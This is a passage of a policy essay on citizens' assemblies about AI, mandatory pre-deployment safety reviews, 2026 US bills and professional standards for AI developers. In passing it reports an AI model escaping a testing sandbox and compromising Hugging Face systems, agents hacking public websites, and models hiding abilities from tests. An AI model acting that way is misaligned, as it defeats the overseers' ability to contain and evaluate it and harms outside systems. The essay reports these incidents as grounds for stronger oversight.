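Organisers also set quotas for age, sex, region and sometimes political leaning, all at once. A volunteer with a rare combination of traits may then be almost certain of a seat, while others have hardly any chance. Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues published an algorithm in *Nature* in 2021 that reduces this unfairness. It looks for a lottery that meets the quotas and gives the volunteers least likely to be chosen the best possible chance.

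Quotas cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. If people with a keen interest in AI are 30% of the population but 60% of the volunteers at every level of education, they will get about 24 of the 40 seats, however carefully the organisers balance education. A representative assembly would give them 12. Organisers can add a quota for attitudes, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 for concern about climate change, but they need a reliable figure for the whole population. Quotas also cannot bring in people who would never volunteer to spend a weekend at an assembly.

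A weighted draw only partly corrected for who volunteered for an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that organisers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people in 2025. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for four days of meetings. People with a university education made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, but the weighted draw cut their share to 37.5% of the 40 members. People on the political right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of members, which left them about one seat short of their share of respondents. The members were also regular voters, and the draw had not tried to correct for that.

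California's selection method made this problem worse. The state invited every resident to join an online discussion of AI in May 2026, then drew the members of its smaller live forums from people who had signed up, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. A lottery can balance the ages and jobs of those chosen, but people who sign up without a personal invitation are a more unusual group than people who answer a letter.

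### Briefings, witnesses and the vote

Members need a balanced briefing, which depends partly on who gives it. At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory lecture and spoke again on the second day. One of the 20 final proposals asked for lasting public funding of AI research at institutions including EPFL. This doesn't prove that the professor influenced anyone. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the questionnaire. Still, a sponsor could easily avoid doubts about the speaker's influence by having someone else give the first lecture.

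The Snohomish organisers may have kept the assembly too separate from the county government. The speakers included professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. No county employees spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the people they were writing rules for.

This problem would be worse for an assembly on frontier AI, because confidentiality agreements limit what developers' staff can tell the participants. The organisers could ask each developer in writing for its raw test results and publish any refusal alongside the assembly's recommendations.

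After the hearings, members break into small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps confident speakers from taking over. Stanford's online platform automates much of this job by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet participants and intervening when somebody is rude. The groups then turn complaints into proposals. In Snohomish, one group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while other members preferred 5%.

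The voting rule matters because the group is small. Even a random group of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a 60–40 vote is weak evidence of what the whole population would decide after the same study. Snohomish required 80% support, and 35 recommendations passed, including human control of final decisions and a board to oversee the county's AI systems. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments failed with 79%, one vote short if all 29 members counted by KNKX voted.

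The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* lists 40 members rather than 29. If both counts are right, 11 people dropped out, and the assembly may have lost some of the balance the lottery gave it. Organisers should publish the make-up of both the group that starts and the group that votes.

### Do members learn and change their minds?

Members have mostly become more favourable towards AI during these assemblies. In Meta's 2023 forum, the share who thought AI has a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Members of the Swiss assembly also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end.

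They also became more aware of some faults. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In Snohomish, a member who had hoped to "stop everything" came to see how AI could help with translation, while a software engineer who used AI every day began to give more weight to its social effects. Chang and colleagues similarly found that the views of people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved closer together.

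Some of these changes might have happened without deliberation. Meta's forum had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys without deliberating, which lets researchers subtract any general drift in opinion. The figures above are the raw changes. Uneven participation also weakens the comparison, since only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group finished. Those who spent a weekend discussing chatbots were probably more open to them from the start.

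This pattern seems to conflict with the finding by Tully, Longoni and Appel that people who know less about AI are more receptive to using it. One possible explanation is that assembly members arrive with vague fears and experts answer some of them. Another is that members hear mostly from people who work with AI and like it. Either way, a campaigner who wants the public to be more alarmed about AI shouldn't count on an assembly to make them so.

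### Does anyone act on the recommendations?

The most cited figures on the uptake of assembly recommendations come from a 2020 OECD report, which collected 289 deliberative processes but had implementation data for only 55. Public authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of those 55 cases, and none in about one in ten. These figures may overstate uptake, because authorities that ignored their assembly had little reason to track what happened to its recommendations. Many of the cases also concerned local matters such as planning, where the sponsor could simply do what members asked.

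Adoption also doesn't prove influence, because a government may adopt proposals it already planned to carry out. Joan Font and colleagues followed several hundred proposals from participatory processes in Spain and found that authorities were less likely to adopt those that cost more or challenged existing policy. A binding safety review for AI would do both. To show that the assembly had influence, a sponsor could deposit its plans with an auditor before the assembly meets and publish them afterwards for comparison.

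Even a president's promise may not ensure that a government acts on an assembly's proposals. Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the members rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10.

Governments have a short and mostly unimpressive record with citizens' assemblies on AI. The UK People's Panel on AI brought 11 members of the public to events around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They made seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI, but Connected by Data, the campaign group that organised the panel, had no power to carry them out. Belgium convened 60 citizens during its presidency of the EU Council in early 2024. They finished in April, a month after the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, so they could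 influence how governments applied the law but had little chance to change its contents.

The newer exercises have not yet produced much either. The Snohomish council recognised its assembly's work in July 2026, but that doesn't commit it to any of the report's 35 recommendations (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, 2026). California published its residents' priorities in October. Holding AI companies accountable for harm was among the three most popular themes, but the state promised only that the results would "help guide policy decisions" (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI in its first interim report and had to recommend it again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*,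 2026).

Ordinary consultations, which are open to anyone, may do no better. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined government consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia. It found that few people took part and that officials showed little sign of responding to those who did.

Companies have been more willing to hold forums than to report what they changed as a result. In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash backed a Stanford deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Meta was the only one of the six on the list of eight frontier developers in the California report on frontier AI policy. Participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them if users had to approve the final action. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's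 chief AI officer welcomed the results as support for what the company was already doing, saying they "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted but no product that Meta changed.

The clearest example of public input changing a company's product came from an online survey exercise rather than an assembly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, without briefings or discussion. Anthropic turned the results into a "public constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and about half of its ideas overlapped with the company's own list. A small research model trained on the public version showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In March 2024 Anthropic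 said that it had added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. That principle was uncontroversial and required little change from the company.

### Binding power, cost and speed

Critics object that a citizens' assembly's recommendations aren't binding. Defenders reply that they shouldn't be, because nobody elected the members and voters can't remove them. They add that a respected assembly can make it politically safer for politicians to act. Their best example is Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017 and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. But the assembly's influence depended on a parliament willing to call that referendum. An assembly on AI needs a similar partner, such as a legislative committee that has agreed to vote on its proposals.

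Cost is a weaker objection. Climate Assembly UK, with about 110 members over six weekends, cost roughly £520,000. In Snohomish, paying each member $500 would have cost at most $20,000. These are small sums for a government, but a campaign group would need a donor, who may want to influence the question the assembly considers.

A more serious problem is that assemblies are slow. The Swiss assembly finished in November 2025 and published its report in February 2026. In Snohomish, nearly a year passed between the news reports that prompted the assembly and the presentation of its recommendations. An engineer with ten days until a release can't wait for either. Online methods are faster, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues for gathering public views quickly because companies are already deploying agents. But faster methods usually leave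 out some of the study and discussion that distinguish an assembly from a poll.

A citizens' assembly on AI should settle general rules in advance rather than judge individual models. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global assembly, independent of both AI companies and governments, to help set the pace of development. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but will defect if they expect others to. Each developer and each government would prefer a shared slowdown to a dangerous race if it could trust its rivals to slow down too. Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires verification and a witness all sides find credible, and that evaluators hired by the companies can't be that witness.

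Their diagnosis is plausible, but the US and Chinese governments would both have to trust the same group of citizens, and neither has agreed to. A national assembly could start smaller, by deciding what should happen whenever a model scores above its developer's danger threshold. A legislature could then write the answer into law before the next such score.

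## Campaigning for a safety review before a model is released

A pre-deployment review examines a model's dangers before the developer releases it or uses it widely inside the company. It is supposed to let people outside the company see dangerous test results so that they can act on them. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted such reviews to be mandatory, but "safety review" can mean anything from a summary the developer posts on its own website to a licence it must have before it can sell the model. A campaign that doesn't specify which kind of review it wants will probably get something close to the summary.

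### What a campaign has to specify

Most laws cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them, because the developer knows the figure in advance and can't easily disguise it. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes serious risk above 10^25. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep getting more capability from less of it. Some laws add a revenue test, which exempts start-ups even if they build a dangerous model. Laws also have to define when an updated model counts as a new one.

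The reviewer could be a government office, a private firm or the developer itself. Government staff can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, but AI companies can pay the same experts far more. Private firms can expand faster, but they depend on developers for work. Credit rating agencies had that problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the banks selling mortgage securities and gave those securities top ratings.

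Reviewers who can only prompt the finished product learn roughly what a customer could. They also need the company's raw test results and a version of the model without its safeguards, since a thief or a clever user may get around them. The most intrusive demand is for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

A campaign should also decide whether the review covers use inside the company. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a testing sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The danger arose during testing, so a review timed to a product launch could easily have missed it.

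The most important choice is what happens if the reviewers do nothing. Under an approval rule, the developer can't release the model until the reviewer agrees, while a blocking rule allows the release unless the reviewer objects in time. An understaffed reviewer therefore holds up safe models under an approval rule and lets dangerous ones through under a blocking rule. A reviewer with neither power can still embarrass a company, but only if allowed to publish its findings. At a minimum, the public version should list the tests, how long the reviewers had and anything they asked for and didn't get.

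These choices would decide what happens to the engineer whose model failed a dangerous-capability test ten days before release. If reviewers were entitled to access the model 45 days before release, they would already have had it for 35 days and would be expecting the engineer's result when they received it. If they could also block the release, the managers would have to persuade them that the test was flawed.

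### What existing arrangements provide

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models that companies choose to share. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. The institutes have expertise, but a developer can decline to take part or can hand over the model late.

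SB 53 requires developers to publish information but doesn't require a safety review before a model is released. A developer must post a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public doesn't see these summaries.

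A stronger rule can be removed late in the process, as happened with New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only with amendments that brought it close to SB 53, removing the bar on release and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect in January 2027.

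The EU has gone further. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models before selling it in Europe, and in most cases they must bring in outside evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval before releasing one.

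Cole Salvador's 2024 paper *Certified Safe* proposes requiring regulatory approval for AI, modelled on drug and aircraft regulation. A developer planning one of the largest projects would need permission before large-scale training and again before deployment. The first requirement addresses part of the problem of internal use, because a regulator would be involved before the model existed. Salvador acknowledges that it is hard to specify what a model must do to pass, and to run experiments that reliably show whether it does.

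| Arrangement | Who examines the model | When | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Government testers | When the company shares the model | The company |
| SB 53 | The developer | Report due by release | The company |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | Report due by release | The company |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Report due before sale in the EU | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
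| *Certified Safe* (proposal) | A regulator | Before training and before deployment | The regulator, by withholding approval |

The White House has its own voluntary scheme. In August, five Democratic senators complained that its oversight was unpredictable and that its standards for judging whether a model threatens national security were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A voluntary scheme can be arbitrary as well as weak. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't prepare for it or challenge a decision.

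### Four models in seven weeks

Suppose a developer releases four models in seven weeks, and each needs 45 days of review. At that rate, an average of about 3.7 models will be under review at once (4/49 models per day × 45 days). If each review needs ten people, this developer alone will occupy about 37 reviewers.

The calculation assumes that releases come at a steady rate, that all four models count as new, and that reviewers start each one immediately and take the full 45 days. It also assumes that no model fails and has to be reviewed again. If one in four needed a second full review, the average number under review would rise to 4.6. Eight developers working at the same pace would have about 29 models under review, though they probably wouldn't all release so often.

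A small shortage of staff soon causes long delays. An office that could handle only three 45-day reviews at once would finish one every 15 days on average, while a new model arrived about every 12 days. After a year, five or six models would be waiting, and the next one would wait around 80 days before its review began.

Legislators can shrink the queue by exempting minor updates or shortening the review. If only two of the four models counted as new, the average would be 1.8, and if all four had a 21-day review, it would be 1.7. Legislators can also pay for more reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to fund faster reviews, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, although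 the agency disputed their data. Someone reviewing an AI model would face the same deadline pressure on day 44.

Bills tend to cover a review office's duties in much more detail than its staffing. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that one leading House bill creates the official in charge in a single line of its definitions. That official would have to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, license private reviewers, process their reports and define a "substantial modification". A campaign for a safety review should ask for the office's budget and hiring powers in the same bill.

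### From the summer's incidents to the September accord

The idea of a federal review office predates 2026. In the previous Congress, a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

The summer's incidents made such proposals more urgent. Days after the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites when they pressed for a vote on their own testing bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The New York Times later reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the breach and that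 the company had ignored them (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, including the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned, warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. For a few days it looked as though Congress might respond. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described disagreements over how far the bill should go.

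The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would have required developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could have blocked a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could have challenged the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no text.

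President Trump called the danger a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the six-week recess.

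On September 16, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), signed the letter and published it. The other signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They all asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory and independent evaluation of advanced models, and a federal floor that states could build on. They also wanted more examination of models before companies used them, whether internally or externally. They did not specify how long reviewers should have or who could stop a release, two questions that Senate negotiators were still arguing about.

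On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Then Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release and the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

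Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to defeat a request for unanimous consent. He argued that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The episode doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill, and nobody has counted whether it has the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate.

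Later that day the White House released the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", an agreement between the President and AI executives. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models hacking into systems, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review internal reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball noted that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

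The campaigners got outside assessment, but on terms the companies could abandon, without government-set standards or anyone with the power to stop a release. The agreement does say that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, so campaigners could reasonably demand that next. A company that has promised outside assessment will find it awkward to argue that a law requiring it is unworkable.

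### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires a safety review before an AI company releases a model. Campaigners need to know which proposals have a text that Congress could vote on, because news reports often call every proposal a "bill".

Two of the bills whose text is available date from July. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (Curi, 2026) described Warner's earlier proposal before it was introduced. The proposal would require government testing of the most advanced models. Developers would have to give a model's weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Like SB 53's fines, that amount is too small to matter to a company of Anthropic's size.

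Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, private reviewers would assess the largest developers. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that the Commerce Department would license these reviewers as "independent verification organizations". Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks arising from internal use, and penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. The bill has been in committee since July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

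The newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is only an outline, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House released on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would include outside checks on developers' work and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The three members are still asking experts for comments on the text.

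| Proposal | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Introduced | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061 | Introduced | NSA access 21 days before release |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced, in committee | Licensed private reviewers for the largest developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Homeland Security could order a shutdown |
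| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Blocked on the Senate floor, September 29 | Safety board access 45 days before release |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Draft, talks stalled in September | Government power to block unsafe models |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Outside checks and an emergency stop |

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Cruz said in September that his committee could take up a bill only in the session after the election.

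### The price of a federal law

Many Republicans and companies want preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, in return for federal rules. Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development in a June draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and kept it in the FRONTIER Act. The Senate negotiators' draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The SAFE AI outline would instead let states adopt stronger protections.

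ARI opposes the FRONTIER Act's preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

Accepting preemption would mean giving up the chance that a state might adopt pre-deployment review during those three years, and New York's legislature nearly adopted it. No existing state review would be lost, because neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains one. For someone whose main goal is pre-deployment review, this could be a good trade for a federal reviewer with the power to block a model, but it would be a bad one for a federal version of SB 53. A campaign could also ask that preemption begin only when the federal office is staffed and has completed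 its first reviews, so that a slow start doesn't leave a gap in oversight.

Campaigners have some influence over AI legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after governors from both parties and child-safety groups objected. Blocking a law is generally easier than passing one, though, so the vote doesn't show that the same coalition could win a mandatory safety review.

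### City councils, foreign parliaments and protests

Campaigners who fail at the national level can try city governments. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI on October 5, 2026, on bills that included rewards for whistleblowers. A city is unlikely to delay a national release, but it buys a lot of software and could refuse to buy models that nobody outside the company has tested.

Foreign legislators can also press a company to keep its promises. In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI organised an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and didn't publish a detailed account of its safety tests until late April. It gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after release. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and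 had earlier explained that the March version was "experimental".

The dispute was largely about what counts as a release. Millions of people could use the experimental version, so its dangers were the same whatever Google called it. The parliamentarians asked the company to define deployment in its ordinary sense and to set a timetable for publishing its safety evaluations. A law requiring safety reviews needs the same definition, or developers could avoid review by labelling every new model a preview.

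The Gemini letter was much narrower than the best-known open letter on AI, in which the Future of Life Institute asked in March 2023 for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, but no major developer paused. It probably did more to draw attention to the issue than to change any company's plans. The Gemini letter got far less attention, but anyone can check whether Google publishes its next safety report on time.

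Protests have mostly been small. About 60 people demonstrated over the Gemini release outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and a few activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's offices that September. A demonstration of 60 people puts little pressure on a company that earns billions. But PauseAI organised both the June demonstration and the parliamentarians' letter on the same complaint two months later, so the demonstration may have been useful mainly because it helped recruit people with more influence.

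### Lobbying and election money

AI companies don't all want the same rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI as the most supportive company in the Senate talks in September. A company can sincerely want federal rules and still want them to be light and to replace stricter state ones.

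Trade groups are often more openly opposed than their members. ArcaMax reported that a policy director at NetChoice, which represents technology companies, supported the June draft in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and said its data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets. So a company can support legislation in public while its trade group works to remove the audits.

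Companies and investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours light national rules over state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees, including one with $20 million for California.

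On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former congressman, also leads ARI, so some advocacy for stricter rules is closely linked to a group that a frontier developer funds. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but voters should know who is paying, because a rule that Anthropic can easily meet may be harder for a smaller rival.

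These sums matter even if they don't decide a race. Some of the ads against Bores attacked his earlier work at the data company Palantir rather than the RAISE Act. Since few voters rank AI among their top issues, a committee that wants to punish a legislator for an AI bill will probably do better to attack them on something else. Other legislators will still understand why the committee spent the money. A campaign for review can recruit many sponsors from both parties so that no single one is an easy target.

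### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of a review is delay. A developer that waits 45 days may lose customers, and the public may get a useful product later. The delay is shorter if reviewers work alongside the company's own testers, though that only helps if the developer doesn't change the model much afterwards. Urgent fixes need an exception, because a company shouldn't have to wait 45 days to close a security hole.

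Safety reviews carry a real risk of leaks, especially if a law requires developers to hand over model weights, because every extra copy gives spies another target. Reviewers can avoid making copies by working on the developer's own machines, and outside assessors already work inside some AI companies. An agency that insists on keeping the weights should have to explain which test requires it and show that its security is at least as good as the developer's.

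Current tests can give a developer useful warnings, even though they can't certify that a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that doing so took its experts hours rather than minutes for some newer models. Other critics doubt that the tests are good enough to justify delaying a product, because a model can hide an ability and a company might present a pass as proof that its model is safe. The law could forbid companies from advertising a completed review as government approval.

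Cruz and others also worry about a patchwork of state laws. Fifty different reviews would be wasteful, and harder for a small developer to afford than for Google. Congress can solve this with a single strong federal review. Until it does, states could agree to accept each other's reviews, so that a developer would need only one.

The hardest objection to answer is Johnson's argument that restrictions would make America lose its edge over China. A review law could apply to any model sold in the United States, wherever the developer is based, so foreign companies would gain no advantage with American customers. It would be much less effective for foreign models whose weights anyone can download, and it wouldn't slow a foreign government's own use of AI.

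How far a developer would fall behind depends on whether the review covers internal use. If it covers only public release, the company can keep training its next model during the review, so each product is up to 45 days late but the delay doesn't grow. If the company must also wait before using a model internally, and it relies on each model to help build the next, the delays could add up to 180 days over four models. But an escape like the one in the summer could happen during internal use, long before any customer saw the model. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers use a new model internally under tight security during the review, and require them to stop if the model scores above the danger threshold.

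## Setting and enforcing professional standards for AI developers

Even a well-run safety review depends on people inside the company reporting test results honestly. Professional standards, which are rules of conduct or competence for members of an occupation, are supposed to make them do so even when their employer would rather they didn't. But AI developers can usually keep working after breaking a computing society's code, whereas doctors and civil engineers can lose the right to practise if they break their profession's rules.

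### What makes a standard binding

In the United States, an engineer who wants a licence typically needs an accredited degree, two examinations, four years of experience and recommendations from other licensed engineers. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that when builders submit designs for a road or a public building to a state agency, a licensed engineer has to authorise them. Only that engineer needs a licence, however many people worked on the design. If engineers practise beyond their competence, the state can fine them or take away their licences, and people harmed by their work can sue them.

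A client who wants to build an unsafe bridge can't overrule the engineer, because the agency won't accept the design without the engineer's signature. An engineer who signs an unsafe design could lose their career over one job. Medicine works similarly, because a hospital can't treat patients without doctors, and a licensing board can stop a doctor from practising.

Engineers also have a stated duty to the public. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), engineers whose judgment is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify their employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate". They must not sign plans that break engineering standards, and if a client insists, they must tell the authorities and withdraw from the project. The code's confidentiality rule exempts disclosures that the code requires. NSPE is a voluntary society and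 can't revoke licences, but state licensing boards enforce similar rules.

NSPE's ethics board has applied its code of ethics to software. In one case, an engineer proposed software that would extend the life of power-plant equipment but make its pollution monitoring inaccurate. The board concluded that writing the software would be inconsistent with the engineer's duty to public health and safety.

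| What makes a standard bind | Civil engineers | People who build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled entry | Degree, examinations and experience | A company can hire anyone |
| Duty to the public | Professional codes and state rules | Voluntary codes |
| Power to refuse to sign off | The agency won't accept an unsigned design | No law requires an individual's signature |
| Disciplinary body | State licensing board | Computing societies, for their own members |
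| Loss of the right to practise | The board can revoke a licence | An expelled member can keep the same job |

AI developers therefore have a written duty to the public, but almost nothing enforces it. Extending the existing engineering licence to them would change little, because nearly all states exempt engineers employed in industry, and that exemption would cover a frontier developer's staff. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) traces the exemption to the early twentieth century, when employers agreed to licensing as long as they could still use unlicensed engineers for most tasks. In 2012, only 31% of civil engineers and 9% of electrical engineers had a licence.

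### Codes for people and standards for companies

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is one of the largest professional societies for computer scientists. Under its current code, adopted in 2018, members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems and report signs of danger. If their leaders don't act, members may need to blow the whistle. Under the code of IEEE, a similar society for electrical and electronics engineers, members should also put public safety first and disclose dangers promptly.

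The two societies' joint *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* is more specific about sign-off, which engineers should give only if they have a well-founded belief that the software is safe. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (Wright, 2007) quotes a clause that requires engineers to avoid false claims about software, as well as "speculative, vacuous, deceptive, misleading, or doubtful" ones. This clause would apply well to a system card. Another clause makes engineers responsible for reporting errors in software and its documents.

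BCS, the British professional body for computing, has a code of conduct and a public register of members who have earned chartered status. It can discipline members and strike them off, but British companies don't have to hire from the register.

Other standards apply to organisations. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for identifying ethical concerns while designing a system and turning them into technical requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to control the risks of AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

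| Standard | Who it applies to | What it asks for | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM and IEEE codes | Members | Assess risks and report dangers | Expulsion |
| BCS code and register | Members | Competence and regard for the public interest | Expulsion and loss of chartered status |
| NSPE code | Members, mostly licensed engineers | Refuse to sign unsafe plans, and report when overruled | Expulsion, or loss of licence under matching state rules |
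| IEEE 7000 | Organisations | A process for handling ethical concerns in design | None, unless a contract or law adds one |
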